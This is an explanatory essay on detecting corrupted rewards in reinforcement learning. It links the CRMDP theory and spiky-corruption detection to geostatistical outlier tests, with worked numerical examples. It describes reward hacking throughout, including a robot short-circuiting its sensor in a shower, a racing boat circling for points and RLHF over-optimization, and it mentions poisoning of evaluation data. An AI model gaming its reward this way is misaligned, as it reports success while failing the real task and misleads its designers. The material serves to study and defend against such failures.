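# When reward hacking looks like a local outlier and when it blends in smoothly

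## Corrupted reward and why it needs assumptions to detect

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems, such as game-playing programs, robots and language models, by trial and error. The system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which its designers intend to be high when it does well. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect more reward.

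Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, and the reward a system receives may be wrong in some situations. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits such an error to raise its reward without doing any better at the task. One way to look for these errors is to compare the reward in each situation with the rewards in similar situations. This comparison easily exposes a single wrong value among correct ones, but it may miss an error shared by a whole group of similar situations.

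### The robot in the shower

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then delivers the highest possible reward. The true reward is the score the designers intend a state to receive, which is close to zero for a robot idling in the shower. The observed reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the score the system actually receives. Any difference between the two is corruption, whether it comes from a bug, a biased rater or a loophole. A robot that learns from observed reward will learn to stand in the shower even though its learning algorithm works perfectly.

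Corruption is a harder problem than noise. A noisy sensor reads too high on some visits and too low on others, so the errors average out. The shower gives full reward every time, so further visits only make the agent more confident in its wrong estimate.

Everitt and colleagues measured the effect in a small simulated grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, a goal tile had an observed and true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, had an average observed reward of 0.923 and an average true reward of 0.0085, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who saw only the observed reward.

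### A formal model

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function and call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. It is the tuple ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩, where R is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, Ṙ is the true reward function and C is the corruption function. In state s the system observes

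R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the observed one. C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged where the sensor works. A policy can depend on the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, but that history never includes the true reward.

Regret measures a policy's failure in a given world. Over t steps, it is the expected total true reward of the best policy for that world, minus the expected total true reward of the policy being evaluated. Designers do not know in advance which world their system will meet, so the theory uses worst-case regret, the largest regret across all the worlds in some class.

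### The mirror world

The CRMDP No Free Lunch theorem states that if the class allows every true reward function to occur with every corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Replace the true reward Ṙ(s) by 1 − Ṙ(s) in every state, and replace the corruption function C_s(x) by C_s(1 − x), which undoes the reversal before the signal reaches the system. The observed reward is then the same in both worlds. Suppose the robot can either bake cakes in the kitchen or stand in the shower:

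| | Observed reward | True reward, original world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shower reading is false in the original world, while in the mirror world it is correct and the kitchen reading is false. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, however long it explores and however sophisticated its learning rule. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the kitchen collects a true reward of 90 in the original world and 10 in the mirror world, where it could have had 100. A robot that stays in the shower collects 100 in the mirror world and nothing in the original, where it could have had 90. Each has a regret of 90 in one of the two worlds. Splitting the time evenly between the rooms reduces the regret to 45 in both worlds, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret on this pair.

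In general, let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any policy can expect to collect in the original world over t steps. A state's true rewards in the original world and the mirror always add up to 1, so a policy that collects G in the original world collects t − G in the mirror, and the best possible total in the mirror is t − m. The policy's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so the larger one is at least half of M − m. The worst policy's regret in the original world is also M − m, so applying this argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

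Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because observed reward has no connection with true reward if every corruption function is possible. The result is useful because it requires anyone who proposes a remedy to specify how the two are connected.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) recasts the proof as a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the reported payouts flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports from then on. Independently checking one round shows which is true, but only because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops. Even with that evidence in the prompt, the mistakes language models made were to call honest scorekeepers liars. An older model with 72 billion parameters,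 answering in one letter without written reasoning, identified every lying scorekeeper but also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed.

### Choosing an assumption

Every detector of corrupted reward therefore rests on an assumption about how true reward behaves, how corruption behaves, or both. Assuming that only a few states are corrupt is of little help without some clue as to which ones. Everitt and colleagues show this even for an easy environment where high rewards are plentiful and the system can move freely. Suppose the system visits every state and settles on the one with the highest observed reward. The same observations could come from a world where that state has the lowest true reward and a state that looks poor has the highest. Such a world needs only two corrupt states. With n states open to corruption, the average regret per step approaches 1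 − 1/n, close to the maximum. The result also applies to a system that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward.

Evidence of corruption can come from outside the reward signal, such as from states the designers have made trustworthy or from reports about one state that the system receives in another. Another option is to limit the damage without trying to detect corruption. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the highest. This also relies on an assumption, that good states outnumber corrupt ones among those with high observed reward. In the 25-tile grid, with the threshold at 0.8, such an agent averaged a true reward of 0.765 with four goal tiles and 0.049 with one.

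*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) instead assumes that an adversary replaces a small fraction of the reward readings, wherever they occur. This assumption fits an occasional glitch but not the shower, where every reading is false. The paper also proves a limit on what any learner can achieve, again using two worlds that look the same.

Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that true and observed reward never differ by more than some small amount ε, but they rejected this because all their examples violate it. The broken sensor, the system that hijacks its own reward channel, the misread human supervisor and a racing boat that circles for points all involve particular states with high observed reward and little or no true reward. Under the assumption, a policy that maximises observed reward would lose at most 2ε of true reward per step,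 because observed reward could be at most ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best alternative.

The early theory focused on large, isolated errors. This was reasonable given the examples available at the time, but it left out biases that affect nearly every situation. Such a bias can also grow large. For example, a rater who overvalues confidence might add a little to the score of a mildly confident answer and a lot to the score of a very confident one. The error changes little between similar answers, but it is large for the most confident ones.

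### Neighbours and distance

The CRMDP has no measure of similarity between states, so the phrase "next most similar" already goes beyond it. Its definition doesn't place the shower nearer to the sink than to the garage, and the corruption function can take any form in each state. Everitt and colleagues left open how a system should generalise from one state to another when there are too many to visit. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) added a distance between states. They assumed that true reward changes gradually with distance (a Lipschitz condition) and that corruption shows up as spikes.

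An embedding maps states, answers or whole runs to points in a space, with less similar items farther apart. For a robot on a grid, the embedding can be the coordinates of its tile. For a text, it is usually a long list of numbers that a language model computes while processing the text, and texts with similar content or style tend to be close together.

The choice of embedding is also an assumption. Suppose a hotel has a hundred showers, all of which short-circuit the robot's sensor. On the floor plan, each shower is a single false reading surrounded by ordinary ones. In an embedding that groups rooms by what they contain, the showers form a cluster, so each false reading is close to ninety-nine others.

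Once a distance defines which rewards are neighbours, comparing them can expose a corrupted reward that stands out from those around it, much as geostatistical methods can find a faulty sensor among working ones. The comparison fails to detect corruption when the corrupted reward varies along with its neighbours, because they share the error.

### Reward in language models

For language models, the observed reward often comes from another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt serves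 as the state, the whole answer counts as one action, and each answer usually gets a single reward.

A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal vector at the end of the answer into one number, r. Training fits these numbers so that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The score is a proxy because it reflects what raters chose under controlled conditions, which is at best correlated with what later users need. Because the extra layer is linear, answers whose internal vectors are close in this particular embedding must get nearly the same observed reward, whether or not they are equally good.

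If training pushes too hard on the score, real quality first improves and then declines while the score keeps climbing, a pattern that Lambert calls over-optimization. The standard brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r] is the average score, π is the model in training, π_ref is its starting version and β sets the strength of the brake. The penalty is zero while the two versions give every answer the same probability. It grows when the new version favours answers that the old one would rarely have produced. The brake works without any knowledge of which scores are wrong, and it holds back real improvements along with exploits. Most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026. Many developers of reasoning models, which train largely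 on problems whose answers a program can check, have dropped it, because their training runs are longer and they consider such rewards less prone to over-optimization.

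## How geostatistics finds a value that disagrees with its neighbours

Geostatistics is the study of measurements tied to places, such as temperatures at weather stations or metal concentrations in soil. It relies on spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of values at nearby places to be similar. In *Local Measures of Spatial Association*, Livings and Wu (2020) trace the principle to the geographer Waldo Tobler, who wrote in 1970 that "near things are more related than distant things". Their example is the US state of Georgia, where poor counties tend to border other poor counties.

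Where neighbouring values usually agree, one that differs sharply from those around it is worth checking. Puchhammer and Filzmoser (2023), in *Spatially Smoothed Robust Covariance Estimation for Local Outlier Detection*, call such a value a local outlier and point out that it may be ordinary for the dataset as a whole. A summer reading of 20 °C would be normal in a list of a country's temperatures, but odd on a mountain where every other station reported 5 °C.

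A standard model, which Chen, Lu and Boedihardjo (2010), in *GLS-SOD*, use to analyse these methods, splits the value Z measured at a place s into three parts:

Z(s) = f(s) + ω(s) + ε(s).

The large-scale trend f might be the fall in temperature from south to north. The smooth variation ω covers local ups and downs that neighbouring places share, and ε is noise that is independent from place to place. A faulty reading also contains an error that the model has no term for. If the error affects a single place, it looks like an improbably large ε. If it changes slowly across the map, it looks like part of f or ω, and fitting the model will absorb it. The same reasoning applies to rewards, where the reward is the measurement and the embedding is the map.

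### The local difference

The simplest test subtracts the average of a place's K nearest neighbours from its own value:

S(s) = Z(s) − (1/K) · (sum of the K neighbours' values).

The z-test then subtracts the mean of all these local differences from each one and divides by their standard deviation. It flags any place where the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. About 5% of normally distributed values would fall outside that range by chance.

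Suppose seven temperature sensors stand in a row, and the true temperature rises by half a degree from each sensor to the next. Each sensor's neighbours are the ones immediately to its left and right. The two end sensors have only one neighbour each, so they have no local difference.

| Sensor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reading | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 11.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |
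| **One fault** | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 18 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Local difference | – | 0 | −3.25 | 6.5 | −3.25 | 0 | – |
| **Two adjacent faults** | 10 | 10.5 | 18 | 18.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Local difference | – | −3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 0 | – |
| **Growing error** | 10 | 11.5 | 13 | 14.5 | 16 | 17.5 | 19 |
| Local difference | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only the fourth sensor is faulty, its local difference is 6.5, which equals its error. The accurate sensors on either side have differences of −3.25 because the false reading raises their neighbours' average. Statisticians call it swamping when an outlier makes normal neighbours look abnormal.

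With two adjacent faults, each faulty sensor reads 7 degrees too high, but its local difference is only 3.5 degrees because the other fault raises its neighbours' average. This effect, in which outliers hide one another, is called masking. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, an error of a at one place and b at one of its K neighbours changes the first place's local difference by a − b/K. A sensor that reads 3 degrees too high would therefore look normal if one of its two neighbours read 6 degrees too high.

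Seven sensors are too few for the z-test, because one large difference inflates the standard deviation it is divided by. If the row continues to 27 sensors and only the fourth is faulty, the 25 local differences have a standard deviation of 1.625. The faulty sensor then scores 4.0 and each of its neighbours 2.0, so the test flags all three. A threshold of 3 would flag only the faulty one. With the adjacent pair of faults, however, the two faulty sensors and the two accurate ones beside them all score about 2.4 in absolute value. A threshold of 3 misses both faults, while a threshold of 1.96 flags all four sensors, and their scores are too close in size to show which two are faulty.

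In the last case, the error grows by one degree per sensor. The seventh sensor reads 6 degrees too high, almost as large an error as the single fault, yet every interior difference is zero. For an evenly spaced row, the local difference can be rewritten as

S_i = −½ · [(Z_{i+1} − Z_i) − (Z_i − Z_{i−1})].

The local difference measures how sharply the readings bend at a sensor, not their level or slope. An error that is constant or grows linearly from sensor to sensor adds no bend, and even an accelerating error may add very little. If the error at sensor i is 0.1 · i², it reaches 10 degrees at the tenth sensor but changes each local difference by only −0.1. Because that change is the same everywhere, subtracting the mean in the z-test removes it.

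The same cancellation occurs on a two-dimensional map. Chen and colleagues prove that a linear trend drops out of the local difference wherever a place lies at the centre of its neighbours. They see this as an advantage because the simple test stays valid when the true field slopes, but an error that slopes linearly drops out in the same way.

### Remedies for masking and swamping

One remedy is to replace the neighbours' mean with their median, which a minority of extreme values can shift only slightly. This needs more than two neighbours, since the median of two numbers is their mean. If each sensor in the longer row has six neighbours, three on each side, the adjacent faults have local differences of 6.75 and 6.25, while every accurate sensor with six neighbours stays within 1.25 of zero. The test can also use medians to estimate the centre and spread of the local differences. A trimmed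 mean, which discards the highest and lowest neighbours before averaging, works similarly. Both the neighbours' median and the trimmed mean fail once most of a place's neighbours share its error.

Another remedy is to remove outliers one at a time. An iterative test flags only the largest local difference, replaces that reading with a value such as its neighbours' average, and recalculates the rest. In the row with one fault, replacing 18 with the average of 11.5 also stops the test from flagging the two accurate sensors. The method depends on the largest difference belonging to a real fault. Chen and colleagues find that it usually does, but in the row with two adjacent faults, four sensors tie for the largest difference, and two of them are accurate.

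None of these remedies handles a true field that curves. A hilltop is higher than the ground around it, so even an accurate altitude reading there has a large local difference. Chen and colleagues developed a "backward search" for this problem, which fits a trend to the local differences, removes the place that departs most from the fit and repeats until no large departures remain. They compared it with the older tests on simulated maps of 100 or 200 randomly scattered places, where 5%, 10% or 15% of the readings were contaminated, either singly or in clusters. For each combination of settings, they checked each method's ten most suspicious places and gave a win to the most accurate method. The table gives the number of wins for five of the methods.

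| Method | No trend | Linear trend | Curved trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain z-test | 47 | 29 | 0 |
| Iterative z-test | 35 | 16 | 0 |
| Median z-test | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed-mean z-test | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Backward search | 88 | 114 | 141 |

The linear trend was a problem because randomly scattered places rarely lie at the exact centre of their neighbours, so the slope did not fully cancel. Chen and colleagues found that their method improved accuracy over the older local tests by an average of about 10% with a linear trend and 50% with a curved one. The comparison somewhat favoured their method because the simulated trends had the same mathematical form as the one it fits. Still, the older tests' failure on curved fields matters for rewards, because the true reward may have sharp peaks. In the 25-tile grid of Everitt and colleagues, a genuine goal tile worth 0.9 would differ from surrounding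 empty tiles worth 0.1 by 0.8, while a corrupt tile showing 1 would differ from them by 0.9.

### Predicting each value from the others

Kriging, which takes its name from the South African mining engineer Danie Krige, replaces the plain average of the neighbours with a weighted prediction. It first estimates how the covariance between two places falls as the distance between them grows. If the field has a constant mean m, the prediction at a place s is

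Ẑ(s) = m + cᵀC⁻¹(Z − m),

where Z lists the values at the other places, c lists their covariances with s, and C holds their covariances with one another. Nearby places usually get more weight, but two places close together share theirs, because they provide much the same information. When the field has a trend, the fitted trend takes the place of m. The kriging residual is the measured value minus the prediction, and the test flags a residual that is large relative to its estimated standard deviation.

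For the row with one fault, a straight line through the six accurate sensors predicts 11.5 for the fourth, leaving a residual of 6.5. For the row with a growing error, the fitted line rises by 1.5 degrees per sensor instead of 0.5. It passes through every reading, so all the residuals are zero and kriging has modelled the error as part of the trend.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the smooth variation, kriging and their trend-fitted local differences give identical standardised residuals. In the simulations, the backward search did better than a robust form of kriging on about half the datasets and ran at least three times faster. Kriging also requires choosing a covariance model, and a poor choice can make detection much worse.

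Machine-learning researchers call the same mathematics Gaussian-process regression. *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) reports that the standard method is highly susceptible to outliers, and that finding and removing them beforehand is difficult when the data are irregularly spaced or high-dimensional. Text embeddings are usually both.

### Outliers, clusters and hot spots

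Local Moran's I classifies each place by comparing both its own value and its neighbours' values with the average for the whole map. Anselin (1995), in *Local Indicators of Spatial Association*, defines it as

I_i = (z_i / m₂) · Σ_j w_ij z_j.

Here z_i is the value at place i minus the overall mean, m₂ is the average of the squared z values, and the weights w_ij select the neighbours of i and usually add up to 1. A positive result means a place and its neighbours lie on the same side of the mean. A negative result marks either a "high-low" outlier (a high value among low ones) or a "low-high" outlier (a low value among high ones).

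In the seven-sensor row with one fault, the mean is 12.43. The faulty sensor reads 5.57 above the mean and its neighbours average 0.93 below it, so its I is −0.84 and it is labelled high-low. The accurate third and fifth sensors are labelled low-high outliers, which is another instance of swamping.

Using the overall mean can also hide a fault. Suppose the sixth sensor reads 18 instead of 12.5 and the others are accurate. Its local difference is 5.5, but its neighbours average 12.5, slightly above the overall mean of 12.29. Local Moran's I is therefore positive, and the faulty reading counts as part of a "high-high" cluster. A related statistic, local Geary's C, avoids this because it averages the squared differences between a place and each of its neighbours and doesn't use the overall mean.

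To judge whether a value of I is unusual, an analyst can keep the value at place i fixed, shuffle the other values around the map thousands of times and count how often the result is as extreme. Anselin applied this to an index of conflict in 42 African countries between 1966 and 1978. Eleven countries had a negative I, meaning they differed from their neighbours. The strongest case was Rwanda, which had low conflict among high-conflict neighbours. Its probability under shuffling was 0.0285, which would pass a single test at the 5% level. But because there were 42 countries to test, Anselin used a stricter threshold of about 0.0012, and none of the eleven met it. This problem would be far worse with thousands of rewards. PySAL's *Local Spatial Structure*, a guide to a widely used software library, recommends a correction that controls the share of false discoveries.

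A statistically convincing outlier may still be a correct measurement. Anselin suggests that strange observations may reveal coding mistakes or a wrong choice of neighbours. The result also depends on the scale of the neighbourhood. *Auxiliary-task learning for geographic data with autoregressive embeddings* (2020) describes this as a main limitation of local Moran's I and recalculates the statistic at increasingly coarse resolutions. The local difference has the same weakness. If ten consecutive sensors in a long row all read 7 degrees too high, those inside the run have local differences of zero when compared with their immediate neighbours. Comparing a sensor near the middle of the run with 20 sensors on each side gives a difference of about 5.4. Widening the neighbourhood can therefore expose a patch of corruption surrounded by sound values, but not an error that grows steadily along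 the entire row.

Hot-spot statistics look for such patches directly. The best known, the Getis-Ord statistic G_i*, adds up the values at a place and its neighbours and divides by the total for the map:

G_i* = Σ_j w_ij x_j / Σ_j x_j,

with a weight of 1 for the place itself and each neighbour. A high result marks a hot spot. It does not show which value in the neighbourhood is out of line. In the row with one fault, the third, fourth and fifth sensors score 0.45, 0.47 and 0.49, so the highest score goes to an accurate sensor.

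A hot-spot statistic also cannot show that a raised region is an error. If a warm spring heated the ground under the third and fourth sensors to 18 and 18.5 degrees, G_i* would be the same as if the two sensors were faulty and gave those readings. The local difference has this limitation too, since it uses only the readings. But if the true field is assumed to be smooth, a lone value that breaks the pattern suggests a fault. A broad raised region fits that assumption whether it is real or an error, so an analyst needs other evidence, such as readings from a second instrument.

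### Unusual values and unusual positions

Another common meaning of "outlier" is a point that lies far from other points. Esri's *How Spatial Outlier Detection works*, the documentation for a mapping program, gives the example of an air-quality monitor so isolated that more data is needed from the area around it. The monitor's readings may still be accurate. The faulty sensor in the row is not an outlier in this sense, because it stands half-way between its neighbours.

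The local outlier factor (LOF) measures how isolated a point is relative to the local density of points. For a point A and one of its k nearest neighbours, B, the "reachability distance" from A to B is the larger of the distance between them and the distance from B to its own kth nearest neighbour. The local density at A is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from A to its k neighbours. The LOF is the average of the neighbours' densities divided by the density at A. A value near 1 means that A is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a value of 4 means that the neighbours' average density is four times A's. LOF uses only the points' locations unless the analyst adds the readings as an extra coordinate, and the result then depends on how many degrees are treated as equivalent to a metre.

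Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x lies from the centre μ of a cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where Σ is the cloud's covariance matrix. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so the cloud is a narrow diagonal ellipse. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre on a ruler. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the first lies along the ellipse and the second lies across it. If the cloud consists of trusted examples, a point with a large distance is out-of-distribution. It is unlike anything in the trusted set, whatever its reward.

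Masking affects this measure too, because outliers stretch Σ and so reduce their own distances. Puchhammer and Filzmoser describe a robust remedy, the minimum covariance determinant. It searches for the subset of points, often half of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact subset. The method then estimates the centre and covariance from that subset, so outliers outside it cannot distort them.

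Researchers already use position-based tests in reinforcement learning. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Mahalanobis distance to flag abnormal states in six Atari video games, and its robust version did better in most cases. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the same distance to answers in a reward model's internal space. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024), an attacker slightly altered 5% of the records used to evaluate a policy, and LOF flagged few of the altered records. The isolation forest, another general-purpose detector, caught many more but also flagged many unaltered records.

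### Applications to rewards

No published study appears to have applied the local-difference z-test, local Moran's I or Getis-Ord to the rewards of a learning system. The most similar method used in a gridworld is that of Mancuso and colleagues, which counts violations of the Lipschitz condition. The mathematics of these statistics also applies outside geography. *Software Space Analytics* (2026) uses local Moran's I on the internal execution of software, and *Conditional anomaly detection using soft harmonic functions* (2026) compares medical cases through a graph that links similar ones. The latter method flags a case when the labels on similar cases confidently predict a label other than the recorded one.

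Some work on rewards looks for anomalies without using neighbours. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) applies an isolation forest to ten summary features of a reward signal, such as its variance and the number of sudden jumps. This could reveal that something changed during training, but it does not compare the reward for one answer with those for similar answers.

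Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, do use neighbours, though for smoothing rather than detection. During RLHF, their method generates eight answers to each prompt and links them by similarity in the reward model's internal space. It then replaces the list of rewards r with

r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix, L encodes the links and λ sets the amount of smoothing. Each reward moves towards those of similar answers. The method raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, by up to 6.3 percentage points. When Li and colleagues shuffled the internal vectors so that answers had the wrong neighbours, performance fell below that of ordinary training, so the gain depended on a meaningful embedding. The gap between r and r̃ could serve as a local-difference statistic, but the method uses only the smoothed rewards.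 Smoothing would weaken a lone false reward while leaving most of an error that a group of similar answers shared.

The closest published use of a kriging-type residual to find faulty rewards is in robotics. Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, tuned six settings of a simulated walking robot, using the reward from each trial to choose the next settings. In 10% or 20% of trials, the robot met an impassable obstacle at a random moment and fell, so good settings could receive a poor reward. The method fits a Gaussian process whose noise model allows for occasional extreme values, and sets aside trials whose rewards fall in the tails of its predictions. It then fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the remaining trials to choose the next settings. With 20% faulty trials, this roughly restored the performance of runs without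 faults.

The method also set aside some genuine crashes, because a sudden drop from walking to falling does not fit a smooth reward function. Excluding them slightly improved the search in this case, but it shows that the test detects disagreement with a smooth model, whatever the cause. The method needs at least half the results to be sound. That was easy when obstacles appeared at random, whichever settings the robot was trying. But a system that discovers a loophole will keep returning to it and trying variations, so false rewards may soon outnumber sound ones in that part of the embedding.

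## Two gridworlds where corrupted rewards stand out

A robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there and reading its sensor. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". If the reading is falsely high, no other reading contradicts it. Taking the median of many readings is enough in the simplest setting of *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, but it does not help when every reading is false.

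Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the agent information about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. If reports from at most q states are false, and the robot can hear about the shower from more than 2q states, the majority must be right. This solution requires a second source of information, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide.

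Mancuso and colleagues get a similar check from the rewards alone. If similar states have similar true rewards, an uncorrupted reward in one state limits what the true rewards of nearby states can be. They call an environment where this check works a Spiky CRMDP.

### The three assumptions

The method needs a distance d(s, s′) between every pair of states. The units of distance set how fast true reward may change. If it can change by up to 3 points per metre, for example, then each metre counts as a distance of 3. A Spiky CRMDP satisfies three assumptions:

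1. True reward obeys the Lipschitz condition, |Ṙ(s) − Ṙ(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′), for every pair of states.
2. The observed reward of every corrupt state breaks this condition with at least one sound state, so that |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| > d(s, s′).
3. Every corrupt state has a higher violation score than every sound state.

The violation score can be a count or a total. The count is the number of states with which s breaks the condition. The total also allows for how badly it breaks it:

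TLV(s) = Σ_{s′} max(0, |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| − d(s, s′)).

When two states are 2 apart, a reward difference of 5 adds 3 to each state's total, and a difference of 2 or less adds nothing. The published formula has "min" where the definition requires "max". Read literally, it would leave out the violations and add up the slack in the pairs that satisfy the condition.

Everitt and colleagues' positive results relied on a known limit on the number of corrupt states, and sometimes also on a set of states that the designers had made safe. A Spiky CRMDP requires neither, but it does require the distance, and it assumes that corruption is abrupt. This second assumption excludes errors that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because they produce no violations.

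Smooth true reward would not be enough by itself, because it does not exclude the mirror world of the No Free Lunch theorem. Subtracting every true reward from 1 leaves the differences between states the same size. The other two assumptions exclude the mirror world because they leave only one possible set of corrupt states for any set of observed rewards.

### A false reward in the corner

The first of the two test environments, Corners, is a grid of 25 cells. One corner is corrupt, with an observed reward of 11 and a true reward of 6. Distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells (Manhattan distance). The corrupt corner violates the Lipschitz condition with eight sound cells, and these violations total 17. No sound cell has more than two violations or a total above 4.

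The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a simplified version of the Corners grid. This version keeps the false corner and gives it the same count and total. True reward depends only on the column, and every reading except the one in the false corner is correct.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **11 (true 6)** | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
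| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The true rewards satisfy the condition, because no single step changes them by more than 1. The corner's reading of 11 conflicts with these cells:

| Cell | Its reward | Difference from 11 | Distance from corner | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 1, column 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
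| Row 2, column 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 3, column 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 3, column 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 4, column 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 5, column 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **17** |

The cell in row 2, column 3 narrowly avoids a violation because it is three steps from the corner and its reward differs from the corner's by 3. Each of the eight cells in the table has one violation, with the corner, and the largest total among them is 4. The corner therefore ranks first by a wide margin on either score.

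### The detection algorithm

The algorithm takes the observed rewards and the distances, and returns a list of corrupt states:

1. Calculate every state's violation score and sort the states from highest to lowest.
2. Check whether any two of the remaining states break the Lipschitz condition.
3. If they do, move the highest-ranked remaining state to the corrupt list and return to step 2.
4. If they do not, stop.

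On the simplified grid, the algorithm removes the corner and finds no violations among the other 24 cells, so it stops with only the corner on its list.

The proof that the list is exactly right uses each assumption. Because every corrupt state scores higher than every sound one, the algorithm reaches all the corrupt states before any sound state. It cannot stop while a corrupt state remains, because that state still breaks the condition with some sound state, and no sound state has been removed yet. Once the last corrupt state is gone, the remaining rewards are all true and obey the condition, so the algorithm stops before it removes a sound state.

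The procedure resembles the iterative outlier test in geostatistics. Lu, Chen and Kou (2003), in *Algorithms for Spatial Outlier Detection*, tried that test on the populations of 3,192 US counties. It avoided the error of a one-pass test, which had wrongly put Ventura County in California among its ten most suspicious values. But an analyst using the iterative test must choose a threshold or say how many outliers to expect. The algorithm for Spiky CRMDPs needs neither setting because the Lipschitz condition determines when to stop, though someone must already have chosen the right distance.

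The violation count is also less prone to masking than the local difference that Chen and colleagues analyse. Both measures work when only the corner is false. The corner's local difference is then 4.5, and the largest in size for any sound cell is −2. If the cell to the right of the corner also reads 11, the local differences of the two false cells are 2.5 and 2.3, barely larger in size than the −2 of the sound cell below the corner. The violation count still picks out both false cells, because a second false reading does not remove the conflicts between the first and the sound cells. The false cells have counts of 7 and 9, and no sound cell has more than 2.

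### Limits on the true reward

After finding a corrupt state, the agent still needs some reward to use for it. Every sound state s′ limits the true reward of a corrupt state s to the range from Ṙ(s′) − d(s, s′) to Ṙ(s′) + d(s, s′). Combining the limits from all the sound states gives a lower and an upper Lipschitz bound:

lb(s) = max over sound s′ of [R̂(s′) − d(s, s′)],

ub(s) = min over sound s′ of [R̂(s′) + d(s, s′)].

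In the simplified grid, the cell to the right of the corner has a reward of 7 and is one step away, so the corner's true reward must be at least 6. The cell below the corner has a reward of 6, so the corner's true reward can be at most 7. The lower bound equals the true reward, as it does in Corners. This won't happen in general, because the lower bound is exact only if true reward falls as steeply as the condition allows from some sound state to the corrupt one.

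The bounds also limit the agent's regret. Suppose an agent knows which states are corrupt, replaces their rewards with the lower bounds and finds the best policy for these corrected rewards. Call that policy π, and let π* be the best policy for the true rewards. The corrected rewards are never higher than the true ones, so π collects at least as much true reward as corrected reward. It also collects at least as much corrected reward as π* does, because it is the best policy for those rewards. The true reward that the agent loses by following π instead of π* is therefore no more than the gap between the true and corrected totals of π*. That gap comes entirely from corrupt states:

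regret ≤ expected sum, over the visits of π* to corrupt states, of [ub(s) − lb(s)].

If π* makes three visits to a corrupt state whose bounds are 1 apart, the agent loses at most 3. The gap between a corrupt state's bounds is at most twice its distance to the nearest sound state, so the agent loses little from an isolated spike. It could lose much more from a corrupt state in the middle of a large corrupt region.

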